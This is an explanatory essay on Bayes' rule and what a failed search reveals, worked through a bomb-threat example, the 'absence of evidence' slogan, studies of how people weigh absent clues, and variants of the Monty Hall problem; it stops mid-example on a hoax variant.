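# What a failed search for a threat tells you: non-detection, Bayes' rule and the Monty Hall problem

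## Hypotheses, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

Non-detection means that a search, a test or a period of watching ends without finding the threat. Officers sweep a building after a bomb threat and find no bomb, or a radiologist looks for a tumour and sees none. Such a result carries information, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much. When officers find nothing in one place, the probability they had given to finding the bomb there shifts to the remaining possibilities: the bomb is somewhere else, they overlooked it, or there is no bomb. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how the probability of a claim should change given new evidence, tells us how to calculate that shift. The rule goes back to an essay by the English cleric Thomas Bayes, published in the 1760s, after his death.

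A caller says there is a bomb in one of the four rooms of a small building. Before anyone opens a door, the officers put the chance that the call is true at 60%, and the chance that it is a hoax, with no bomb anywhere, at 40%. The caller gave no hint about the room, so the officers split the 60% evenly and give each room 15%. The 60% is high for a real call and is used only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. *Procedures for handling bomb threats*, on the British police's advice site ProtectUK, describes the vast majority of such threats as hoaxes.

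Each of the five possible states of the world (a bomb in room 1, 2, 3 or 4, or no bomb) is a *hypothesis*. No bomb (the hoax) is the *no-threat hypothesis*. The probability of a hypothesis before a new observation is its *prior*, which here is 15% for each room and 40% for the hoax. Its probability after the observation is its *posterior*.

Suppose the officers search room 1 and find nothing. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true. If the bomb is in room 2, 3 or 4, or if there is no bomb, the officers are certain to find nothing in room 1, so those four hypotheses each have a likelihood of 1. If the bomb is in room 1, the likelihood is 0 for officers who never miss a bomb and 0.2 for officers who miss one bomb in five. The *likelihood ratio* of two hypotheses is the likelihood of one divided by the likelihood of the other. For the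 officers who miss one bomb in five, the ratio of "room 1" to "hoax" is 0.2, and the ratio of "room 2" to "hoax" is 1.

The word "likelihood" is confusing because in ordinary English it means the same as "probability". The likelihoods in the example do not sum to 1; with officers who never miss, they sum to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with deaths in the United States. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, and about 1.36 million of the dead came from the 16.6 million people aged 75 or over. The probability that a randomly chosen American who died that year was 75 or over is therefore 57%, while the probability that a randomly chosen American aged 75 or over died that year is about 8%. The 57% is the likelihood of "this person died" on the evidence of old age, and anyone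 who reads it as the chance of dying overstates that chance by a factor of seven.

The probabilities in the bomb example describe what the officers know, so they change during a search even though the bomb does not move. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, treat probability as a measure of missing knowledge. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, coined the name "Mind Projection Fallacy" for mistaking creations of the mind, such as probabilities, for properties of nature.

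Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two main camps. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, which for most of them means spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The even split over the four rooms satisfies both camps, but they would disagree about whether an officer could give room 1 a prior of 30% on a hunch. The split between true call and hoax is easier to base on evidence, since police forces can count how many past calls were real.

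### Why the list must be complete

Bayes' rule requires a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. This means that no two can be true together and that the list covers every case.

Overlapping hypotheses lead to double counting. If room 1 is on the ground floor and the officers listed both "room 1" and "the ground floor" as hypotheses, they would count room 1's 15% twice, and every later sum would be wrong.

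Gaps are easier to overlook, because hypotheses that exclude one another can still all be false. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, in *Proposition properties*, gives the example of a shooting with two suspects. "Suspect 1 fired the gun" and "Suspect 2 fired the gun" cannot both be true, but both are false if a third person fired. In contrast, either "Suspect 2 fired the gun" or "Suspect 2 did not fire the gun" must be true.

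In the bomb example, the hoax is easy to leave out. Officers who think only about where the bomb is will list the four rooms, and since the probabilities have to sum to 1, each room gets 25% when it should have 15%. The rooms are still equally probable, but each probability is too high, and searching increases the error. Suppose the officers never miss a bomb and find three rooms empty. They would now calculate that the bomb is certainly in the fourth room, however probable a hoax was at the start. If they then find the fourth room empty too, every hypothesis on their list is false and the calculation breaks down.

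Leaving a hypothesis off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the officers leave out the possibility of a hoax, no number of empty rooms can convince them of it.

Leaving hypotheses off the list can raise the posteriors of the others but never lower them, a general result given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. The correct probability of a listed hypothesis is its probability on the short list multiplied by the chance that the truth is on that list. For room 1 before any search, that is 25% times 60%, or 15%. A posterior near zero therefore stays near zero when the missing hypotheses are added, but one near 100% may fall a long way. Sherlock Holmes's maxim, that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth, holds only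 if the detective thought of every possibility.

A list of hypotheses may leave out the truth, and the usual remedy is to add an entry for "something else". The statistician L. J. Savage, replying to G. A. Barnard in a discussion posted in 2015 as *The "catch-all" factor*, thought this workable provided one can honestly regard "something else" as rather improbable. But Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every entry, and *Inductive Logic* points out that the probability of an observation given "none of the above" can almost never be calculated. For example, the probability of finding room 1 empty is 1 if the bomb is in the stairwell, but we can only guess at it if an accomplice is carrying the bomb from room to room. The hoax does have a definite likelihood, because every search comes up empty if there is no bomb in the building. From here on, we assume that the four rooms and the hoax cover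 every case.

### The rule as a recipe

Once the list of hypotheses is complete, Bayes' rule has two steps. The first is to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. The second is to divide each product by the total of all the products, so that the results, called the posteriors, sum to 1.

*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2005) gives a simple example that doesn't involve searching. Someone is in the shower, and it is equally likely to be Alice or Betty. Alice always sings in the shower, and Betty sings a quarter of the time. You hear singing. How probable is it that Alice is in the shower?

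| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of singing | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Betty | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| Total | 1 | | 5/8 | 1 |

Counting gives the same answer and shows why the recipe works. If Alice and Betty each take 40 showers, and Alice sings in all of hers and Betty in 10 of hers, then 50 showers have singing and 40 of those are Alice's. Multiplying a woman's prior by her likelihood gives the fraction of all showers in which she was there and sang. Dividing by the total gives her share of the showers with singing, which are the only ones that matter once you have heard it.

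In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and an observation E:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | Hᵢ) is the likelihood of Hᵢ and P(Hᵢ | E) is its posterior. The bracket is the total from the recipe, and it equals the probability of making the observation. Before you listened at the door, the chance of hearing singing was 5/8. Allen Downey explains in *The Dice Problem*, his teaching material on Bayesian statistics, that the products add up to the probability of the observation because the two conditions on the list ensure that exactly one hypothesis is true.

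Often an observation is either certain or impossible under each hypothesis, so every likelihood is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then reduces to ruling out the hypotheses that the observation contradicts and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. The ratios between the remaining probabilities do not change, because those hypotheses all predicted the observation equally well. If one hypothesis was twice as probable as another before the observation, it is still twice as probable after it.

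If the hypotheses are equally probable to begin with, their posteriors are proportional to their likelihoods. Rosenthal calls this the Proportionality Principle, and it applies to Alice and Betty because their priors are equal. Alice is four times as likely to sing, so the singer is four times as likely to be Alice. The shortcut fails when the priors differ. If Betty takes three showers for every one of Alice's, the priors are 1/4 and 3/4, the products are 4/16 and 3/16, and the probability of Alice falls from 80% to 4/7, or about 57%. The priors also differ in the bomb example, where the hoax starts at 40% and each room at 15%, so they have to be included in the calculation.

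### The odds form

The same rule has a second form that is often quicker. The odds between two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. In the bomb example the odds of a true call against a hoax are 60 to 40, or 3:2, and the odds of room 1 against a hoax are 15 to 40, or 3:8. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

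For the shower, the prior odds of Alice against Betty are 1:1 and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/4, which is 4. The posterior odds are therefore 4:1. If Betty showers three times as often, the prior odds are 1:3 and the posterior odds are 4:3. Odds of *a*:*b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the probabilities are 4/5 and 4/7, as before.

That last conversion is valid only when the two hypotheses are the only ones possible. Odds of 3:8 for room 1 against the hoax do not give room 1 a probability of 3/11, because the other three rooms hold 45% of the probability. The odds are still correct regardless of the other hypotheses. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with a murder inquiry in which three suspects hold 92% of the probability. The relative odds among the three are correct however the investigator distributes the remaining 8%. The odds form is therefore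 useful when the full list of hypotheses is long or uncertain, because you can still say how far an observation changes the odds between two of them.

It also separates the prior odds, which people tend to dispute, from the likelihood ratio, which they can usually settle. One officer may start at 3:2 for a true call, while a colleague who has dealt with many hoaxes may start at 1:19, a probability of 5%. They can still agree on how probable an empty room is under each hypothesis. Each will then multiply their own odds by the same likelihood ratio, and their posteriors will differ only because their priors did.

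The priors don't have to be exact either. *Inductive Logic* recommends using a range when a single figure would be falsely precise. If all you know is that neither woman showers more than twice as often as the other, the prior odds of Alice against Betty are between 1:2 and 2:1. After the singing, the odds are between 2:1 and 8:1, so Alice's probability is between 67% and 89%.

When observations arrive one after another, the posterior from each becomes the prior for the next. Suppose you know that whoever is in the shower today will be there again tomorrow, and tomorrow you hear singing again. The odds start at 4:1 and the new likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 16:1, or about 94% for Alice. Multiplying by the same ratio twice assumes that, if it is Betty, her singing today doesn't change the probability that she sings tomorrow. But suppose Betty sings every day in a good week and never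 in a bad one. If she sang today, she will almost certainly sing tomorrow. The second song is then nearly as probable from Betty as from Alice, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay close to 4:1.

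## What an empty search does to the remaining possibilities

Suppose the officers open room 1 and find nothing. We assume throughout this section that they never miss a bomb, since searches that can miss need a calculation of their own. The two-step recipe gives these posteriors:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of finding nothing in room 1 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
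| Room 1 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 15% | 1 | 15% | 17.6% |
| Room 3 | 15% | 1 | 15% | 17.6% |
| Room 4 | 15% | 1 | 15% | 17.6% |
| No bomb (hoax) | 40% | 1 | 40% | 47.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 85% | 100% |

The products add up to 85% because room 1's 15% has gone and the other priors have not changed. Dividing by 0.85 is the same as multiplying by 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The general rule for a perfect search has the same form. If *p* was the probability that the threat was in the place searched, that place drops to zero and the probability of every other hypothesis grows by the factor

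1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Ruling out one place multiplies the probability of every other place by the same factor, which depends only on how much probability the search removed. The factor is about 1.01 if the place had a 1% chance, two if it had a 50% chance, and ten if it had a 90% chance.

Counting gives the same figures, as it did for the showers. In 100 calls like this one, officers would find room 1 empty 85 times, and 40 of those 85 calls would be hoaxes.

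The remaining hypotheses share room 1's 15 percentage points in proportion to their previous probabilities. The hoax gains about 7.1 points and each unsearched room about 2.6. Their ratios to one another stay the same, so the odds of room 2 against the hoax are still 3:8. Giving all 15 points to the other rooms, as if the call had to be true, would be wrong, and so would giving them all to the hoax.

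The probability that there is a bomb somewhere in the building, however, falls from 60% to 52.9%, because it included the room that the officers have just ruled out. So they should now be more worried about room 2 than they were, and less worried about the building as a whole. Each of the three remaining rooms is now more likely to contain a bomb, but these increases don't fully make up for the loss of room 1, because part of its share went to the hoax. If a hoax were impossible, each room would start at 25% and the remaining three would rise to 33.3% each, which keeps the building at 100%.

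An empty search also raises the probability that the threat is in a place nobody can search. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the example of lost keys that might be in your pockets, in your backpack or out in the car, which you are too tired to check. If you start with 50% for the pockets, 30% for the backpack and 20% for the car, and the keys aren't in your pockets, the backpack rises to 60% and the car to 40%, even though you haven't looked there. In the same way, if room 4 is locked and nobody can find the key, its probability still rises from 15% to 17.6% when the officers find room 1 empty.

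The rule's one condition is that finding the room empty was equally likely under every remaining hypothesis. That is true here because the officers picked room 1 without knowing where the bomb was. The condition can fail if the person who picks the room knows where the bomb is, and Fallis and Lewis mainly object to explanations of the Monty Hall problem that skip this check.

### If finding a sign would count, not finding it must count too

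People often search for signs of a threat, such as bear tracks outside a cabin, rather than the threat itself. The tracks may be missing even though a bear came, or another animal may have left similar tracks when no bear came, so the likelihoods are no longer all 0 or 1. Even so, if finding the sign would make the threat more probable, not finding it must make the threat less probable.

The proof is short. Write H for the hypothesis and E for finding the sign. Finding the sign raises the probability of H when the sign is more probable if H is true than if H is false:

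P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

Whether or not H is true, you either find the sign or you don't, so the chance of finding it and the chance of not finding it add up to 1. Subtracting each side from 1 reverses the inequality:

P(not E | H) < P(not E | not H)

The likelihood ratio for not finding the sign is therefore below 1, and the odds on H fall. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) uses the term "risk principle" for the rule that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. For example, if you would see tracks 70% of the time after a bear's visit and 5% of the time without one, seeing tracks multiplies the odds of a visit by 14, and seeing none multiplies them by 30/95, or about a third.

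Before searching room 1, the officers can work out how each result would change the probability that there is a bomb in the building. They have a 15% chance of finding the bomb, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 85% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 52.9%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by their chances, is 15% × 100% + 85% × 52.9% = 60%, the same as the prior.

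It always works out this way:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first product is the probability that H is true and you find the sign, and the second is the probability that H is true and you don't. These are the only two ways H can be true, so they add up to P(H). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, named the result in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it. The equation also gives a second proof that an absent sign must count as evidence. The prior is an average of the two posteriors, so if one is above the prior, the other must be below it.

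The two shifts are usually of different sizes. One reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay sets out the balance between them, which we can write as

(rise if you find the sign) × P(E) = (fall if you don't) × P(not E)

In the bomb example, finding the bomb in room 1 has a 15% chance and would raise the probability that there is a bomb by 40 percentage points, while finding nothing has an 85% chance and would lower it by about 7.1 points. Multiplying each change by its chance gives 6 points in both cases. The less likely result therefore has to change the probability more, and the two changes are equal only if each result has a 50% chance. An empty room 1 is mild evidence of a hoax because the officers thought the room would probably be empty anyway. If the caller had named room 1 and the officers had put 90% on that room and 10% on a hoax, finding the bomb would add only 10 points, and finding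 nothing would remove all 90.

So nobody can plan a search that will, on average, make them more confident. The officers will probably leave room 1 slightly reassured, but that is no reason to be more confident before they open the door, because the small chance of finding a bomb exactly offsets the likely reassurance. As Yudkowsky puts it, you can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it.

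Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. The court counted a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. It also counted both running away and staying as proof. If every possible observation would raise your probability of a claim, that probability should have been higher before you looked.

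### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The proof contradicts the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan to an argument among geologists about how foreign rocks had reached England. Henry Howorth, who thought that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, asked where the ridge of debris was that a glacier would have left at its front. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that someone had already identified a possible ridge, and that an ice sheet could have existed without one. He attributed the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell ignored the slogan when he argued against a theory that the sea had once covered the land, writing that the sea should have left traces all over the country and that there were hardly any.

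Carl Sagan applied the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to intelligent life on other planets, and Donald Rumsfeld applied it to weapons in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, replies that the slogan is false whenever you are not already certain of the hypothesis, the sign you looked for is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and you take account of everything else you know. Stephens illustrates the last condition with bear tracks. Finding none around your cabin is normally evidence that no bear came, but not if a friend staying with you always covers them up, because you would see none either way.

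Stephens also requires that somebody looked. If nobody has checked a drug for side effects, nobody will have reported any, whether or not the drug is harmful. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the slogan is correct. For any hazard, "we have no evidence of a danger" may describe either a careful search or no search at all.

Stephens's argument shows only which way the probability moves, and the movement may be tiny. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) notes that finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. But fossils are rare, so an expedition would probably fail to find one even if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the chance of finding an intermediate is 2% if the species share an ancestor and 1% if they don't. Finding one doubles the odds of shared ancestry, while finding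 none multiplies the odds by 98/99, which lowers a probability of 50% to 49.7%. Sober explains the slogan's appeal by saying that when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

Downey's blog post *Absence of Evidence* uses the example of unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so Downey puts the chance that they would have found unicorns, if there were any, at 99%. Not having found them is then 100 times as probable if there are none, and a 50% probability that unicorns exist would fall to about 1%. The logic is the same as for the fossils, and the only difference is how strongly we expected to find something. This is also why Bell could argue from missing traces of the sea.

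People make mistakes when they overestimate how likely a search was to find something if it was there. Palaeontologists thought that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous because they had no later fossils of it. In 1938 someone caught a living one off the coast of South Africa. The lack of later fossils was still evidence of extinction, but weaker than people assumed.

Strevens defends the slogan differently, by claiming that the absence of a sign is not *objective* evidence. Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of an intermediate species that may never have existed. If it finds one, everyone must agree that the species existed, whatever they believed about the chance of finding a fossil. If it finds nothing, everyone agrees that the species is less likely to have existed, but they disagree about how much less likely. That depends on how often such animals fossilise and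 how often people find the fossils, and scientists' estimates differ. Without an agreed figure, Strevens argues, they can't tell whether the species probably never existed or whether they haven't looked nearly hard enough.

Strevens admits that this leads to a "rather extreme doctrine", on which no amount of fruitless searching counts as scientific evidence unless someone has searched everywhere. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because people who disagree about a number can still agree on limits to it. If everyone accepts that the dig had at least an even chance of finding any fossil that was there, everyone has to cut the odds by at least half. The objection is much stronger where nobody can defend any such limit.

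Brewer, by contrast, thinks absent evidence should sometimes count even when nobody had much hope of finding any. Certain rocks seem to form only where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, and with few exceptions geologists have found none older than about a billion years. Robert Stern concludes that the present episode of plate tectonics began less than a billion years ago. On the Bayesian account, the lack of older rocks should carry little weight, since rocks that old rarely survive. Brewer argues that geologists should treat it as evidence anyway, because they will then investigate whether the rocks would have survived and what might have destroyed them. That is a good reason to study Stern's hypothesis, but it does not make the hypothesis more probable. Stern's own argument is an ordinary Bayesian one. Other traces of plate tectonics survive from nearly two billion years ago, so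 if plate tectonics had been operating in the period between, traces from then should have survived as well.

### Having no reason to believe something

In the cases so far, someone looked for a particular sign and could at least estimate the chance of finding it. Often the missing evidence is less specific. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) gives the example of someone who leaves a fan on overnight because they know of no good reason to think it is dangerous. People often argue this way, but the argument is hard to fit into Bayes' rule, which needs an observation with a likelihood. Eva and Hartmann point out that Bayesians have "no canonical mechanism" for updating on the absence of relevant evidence.

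They propose adding an unknown quantity, the number of good arguments for the hypothesis that exist, whether or not you have come across them. They adapt the idea from work by Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger on scientists who can find no alternative to a theory. The observation is then "I have not yet found a good argument", and the model has four conditions:

- You are not certain how many good arguments exist.
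- The more of them exist, the more probable the hypothesis is.
- The more of them exist, the less probable it is that you have found none.
- Once you know how many exist, your failure to find one tells you nothing further about the hypothesis.

They prove that under these conditions, failing to find an argument lowers the probability of the hypothesis. The theorem requires only that two possible numbers of arguments have nonzero probability and differ both in how probable they make the hypothesis and in how probable they make your failure to find one.

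Suppose, using invented figures, that you think it equally likely that there are no good arguments for the fan being dangerous and that there are several. The chance that the fan is dangerous is 2% if there are none and 20% if there are several, so you start at 11%. Your search was certain to find nothing if there are none, and had a 50% chance of finding nothing if there are several. Finding nothing therefore raises the probability that there are none from 1/2 to 2/3, and lowers the chance that the fan is dangerous from 11% to 8%.

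The main objection, which Eva and Hartmann raise themselves, is that the method works equally well in reverse. If you also know of no good argument that the fan is safe, the same reasoning should make you think it more dangerous. They accept that anyone who counts only one of these absences is ignoring relevant evidence, and they restrict the method to cases where considering arguments on only one side is legitimate. Their proposed example comes from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, who held that the only case against green goblins existing is the lack of any good reason to believe in them. Eva and Hartmann call this view controversial when Hanson applies it to God.

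A less restrictive answer is to update on having heard no argument for danger and none for safety, and ask which you would more likely have heard if it were true. If dangerous fans start fires that people hear about, while safe fans give nobody anything to report, then hearing nothing either way is still evidence that fans are safe.

### Whether people use absent signs

Doctors use both the presence and the absence of signs to make a diagnosis. If a patient seems to have an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes are evidence for Basedow's disease (Graves' disease), and their absence is evidence against it. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues tested whether people give such absences their proper weight. The title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence shows that it knew the intruder.

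In one experiment, 126 people, mostly students in Milan, worked through 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. Each card had up to five letters printed on it, and a table showed how many cards in each deck carried each letter. The experimenter drew a card from a deck picked at random and told the participants which letters were on it and which were not. They then had to say which deck it had more probably come from, or that both were equally probable. An absent letter can be a better clue than a present one. If 90 cards in deck 1 and 50 in deck 2 carry a B, a card with a B favours deck 1 by 9 to 5, while a card without one favours deck 2 by 5 to 1.

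Cherubini and colleagues designed the problems so that the present letters always favored one deck and the absent letters favored the other. When the present letters favored the correct deck, participants solved an average of 1.29 out of 2 problems, or about 65%. When the absent letters favored the correct deck, participants solved 0.55 out of 2, or about 28%, which is worse than guessing among the three answers. In those problems, 57% of the time, they chose the deck favored by the present letters. When the decks were equally probable, they solved 0.59 out of 2.

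The researchers suspected that the tables caused some of the mistakes, since people had to work out how many cards lacked a letter. So they showed one group of 42 how many cards had each letter, another group how many lacked it, and a third group both numbers. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants were more confident on problems where more of them followed the letters that were present, but their confidence was not significantly related to how many of them answered correctly.

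It is less clear how far this applies to experts. Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier study that had tested the question directly. In that 1981 study, by Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead, physicians did not significantly underrate absent symptoms. The two researchers were cautious about this result because real symptoms occur in groups. A physician who seemed to be using the absence of one symptom might have been responding to the presence of another that usually occurs when the first is absent.

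People reason better about an absence when it is the thing they have to explain. Hsu (2017), in *When something is missing*, describes a pub where customers are supposed to drink both dark and light beer, and asks how easily you would notice one who only drinks light. No single drink breaks the pattern, so you have to judge how surprising the whole run of light beers is. If most customers choose dark half the time, ten light beers in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand. If they choose dark one time in ten, it would happen about 35% of the time, and the run would be only weak evidence that the customer avoids dark beer.

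In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater ran two experiments on judgements of this kind. They varied how much participants should expect an absence and asked whether it was a coincidence or part of a real pattern. The answers were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which the less probable an absence is by chance, the more it suggests that the event never happens. The results may differ from those of the card problems because Cherubini and colleagues always set absent clues against present ones. Anyone who attended mainly to what was on the card would therefore choose the wrong deck whenever the absent letters were the stronger evidence.

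## The Monty Hall problem: an empty place shown by someone who knows

Suppose that, in the bomb example, somebody who knows where the bomb is shows you an empty room. That room's probability may not pass to the other hypotheses in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The standard example is the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after the host of the American television game show *Let's Make a Deal*.

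You face three closed doors. A car is behind one, and a goat is behind each of the others. You choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show you a goat and offers to let you switch to door 2. Should you switch?

The answer depends on some rules that the usual wording leaves out. Fallis and Lewis set out the ones that most people take for granted:

- The car is equally likely to be behind each door.
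- The host always opens a door, but never the one you chose or the one with the car.
- If both of the other doors have goats, he picks one of them at random.
- He always offers you the switch.

Under these rules you should switch, because the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3 and behind door 1 with probability 1/3. Most people who hear the puzzle for the first time think the two doors are equally likely.

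The puzzle is older than its game-show form. Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem* lists versions from 1959, 1965 and 1968, the first by Martin Gardner in *Scientific American*. In Gardner's version, the Three Prisoners problem, a governor has pardoned one of three prisoners. Prisoner A asks the warden, who knows which one, to name one of the other two who will die. If the warden names B, A's chance of a pardon is still 1/3, but C's rises to 2/3.

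The game show version of the problem began with a 1975 letter to *The American Statistician* by the biostatistician Steve Selvin, who put the keys in one of three boxes. Several readers told him that his answer was wrong. Selvin replied in *On the Monty Hall Problem* (1975) that his solution assumed that the host knows which box has the keys and that he chooses at random when he can open either of two boxes. Monty Hall also wrote to Selvin. He pointed out that contestants on the real show could not exchange their box after seeing an empty one, but he agreed that the first box's chance of holding the keys stays at one in three.

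The puzzle became famous in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade* magazine, told a reader to switch doors. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports that she estimated she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing, and that close to 1,000 of the critics had signed with a PhD. She asked schools to test her answer with paper cups and a penny. According to Chance's *Monty Hall and the ‘Leibniz Illusion’*, as many as 50,000 students took part, and almost all of their experiments confirmed that switching doubles the chance of winning. The mathematician Paul Erdős accepted the answer only after a colleague simulated 100,000 games on a computer, and he complained that he still did not understand why it was right.

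### The solution by likelihoods

The reason is that you have learned both that there is a goat behind door 3 and that the host opened that door when he might have opened door 2. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either, so the likelihood of his opening door 3 is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the likelihood is 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood that the host opens door 3 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
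|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Car behind door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Car behind door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 1/2 | 1 |

In the odds form, door 2 and door 1 start at 1:1, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the posterior odds are 2:1.

People who answer "1/2 each" rule out door 3 and scale up the probabilities of the other two doors by the same factor. But the host was twice as likely to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2 as if it was behind door 1. Fallis and Lewis found the same method in a TED-Ed video about another puzzle, the "Frog Riddle", where it also gives the wrong answer.

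The same reasoning covers more than three doors. Selvin passed on a formula from a correspondent, D. L. Ferguson, for *n* boxes of which the host opens *k* empty ones. If you switch to one of the other closed boxes, you win with probability

(*n* − 1) ÷ [*n* × (*n* − *k* − 1)]

Your own box keeps its 1/*n* probability, and the other closed boxes share the rest equally. With four boxes and one opened, switching wins 3/8 of the time and sticking wins 1/4. With 100 boxes and 98 opened, switching wins 99% of the time.

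### How the door came to be open

The likelihoods depend on how the host decides which door to open, so the answer can differ between hosts even when you see the same thing. In each row of this table, you chose door 1 and see a goat behind door 3.

| How door 3 came to be open | Likelihood if the car is behind door 1 | Likelihood if the car is behind door 2 | Chance of winning if you switch |
|---|---|---|---|
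| The host avoids the car and picks at random when he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The host stumbles against door 2 or door 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The host avoids the car and opens door 3 with probability *p* when he has a choice | *p* | 1 | 1/(1 + *p*) |
| The host follows the standard rules, but the priors are 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 | 1/2 | 1 | 4/9 |
| The host opens a door only if you chose the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

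The stumbling host comes from Rosenthal, who calls this version "Monty Fall". The host slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes open another door, which happens to have a goat behind it. In six games with this host, on average, the car will be behind each door twice, and the host will fall against door 3 three times, once for each position of the car. You can see a goat behind door 3, so the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2.

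A host who never reveals the car may still prefer one door to another. Suppose that when he has a choice he opens door 3 with probability *p*. The products are then *p*/3 for door 1 and 1/3 for door 2, so switching wins with probability 1/(1 + *p*). Fallis and Lewis's "Lazy Monty" opens door 2 only when he has to, because its latch is stiff. In that case *p* is 1, and the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. In Rosenthal's "Monty Crawl", the host is so tired that he always opens the nearest door he can. In that case *p* is 0, so if he opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2. Since 1/(1 + *p*) is always at least 1/2, switching is never worse than staying, as long as the three doors were equally likely at the start.

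With unequal priors, switching can be a mistake. Suppose, as Fallis and Lewis do, that the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15, and that the host follows the standard rules. If you choose door 1 and he opens door 3, the odds of door 2 against door 1 double from 2 to 5 to 4 to 5. Door 1 now has a probability of 5/9, so sticking is the better choice. You would have done better to start with door 2, the least likely one, and then switch, which wins 13 times out of 15.

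A host who can choose whether to open a door is more dangerous. Tierney visited Monty Hall at home and played the game with him using cardboard doors. Under the standard rules, Tierney won four cars in ten rounds of sticking and eight in ten rounds of switching. Hall then reread vos Savant's column and noticed that it didn't require him to offer a switch. From then on, if Tierney picked a goat, Hall opened that door at once and ended the game. He offered a switch only when Tierney had picked the car, and Hall won the next eight rounds.

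Most hosts of this kind would be less strict. Suppose the host always opens a door when you have chosen the car, and opens one with probability *m* when you have not. The likelihoods are 1/2 for door 1 and *m* for door 2, so you should switch only if *m* is more than 1/2. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly, nobody can answer vos Savant's question without knowing the host's motivation.

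### The same puzzle with a bomb

You are standing in room 1 of three, and you know that exactly one of them contains a bomb. A guide who knows where it is, and who will not open your door or the bomb's, opens room 3 and shows you that it is safe. The probability that the guide opens room 3 is again 1/2 if the bomb is in room 1, 1 if it is in room 2 and 0 if it is in room 3. Room 2 now has the bomb with probability 2/3, so staying where you are is safer. If instead a gust of wind had blown open the door of room 3 and shown it to be safe, and could as easily have blown open the door of room 2, the probability would be 1/2 for each of rooms 1 and 2, and moving would make no difference.

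An ordinary failed search is like the wind opening a door, so the probability that the bomb was in the empty room spreads over all the remaining hypotheses. This is true even if the officers start with the room they think most probable, because their choice still doesn't depend on where the bomb actually is.

The difference is larger when a hoax is possible. Suppose the prior is 20% for each of the three rooms and 40% for a hoax, and if there is no bomb, the guide opens room 2 or room 3 at random.

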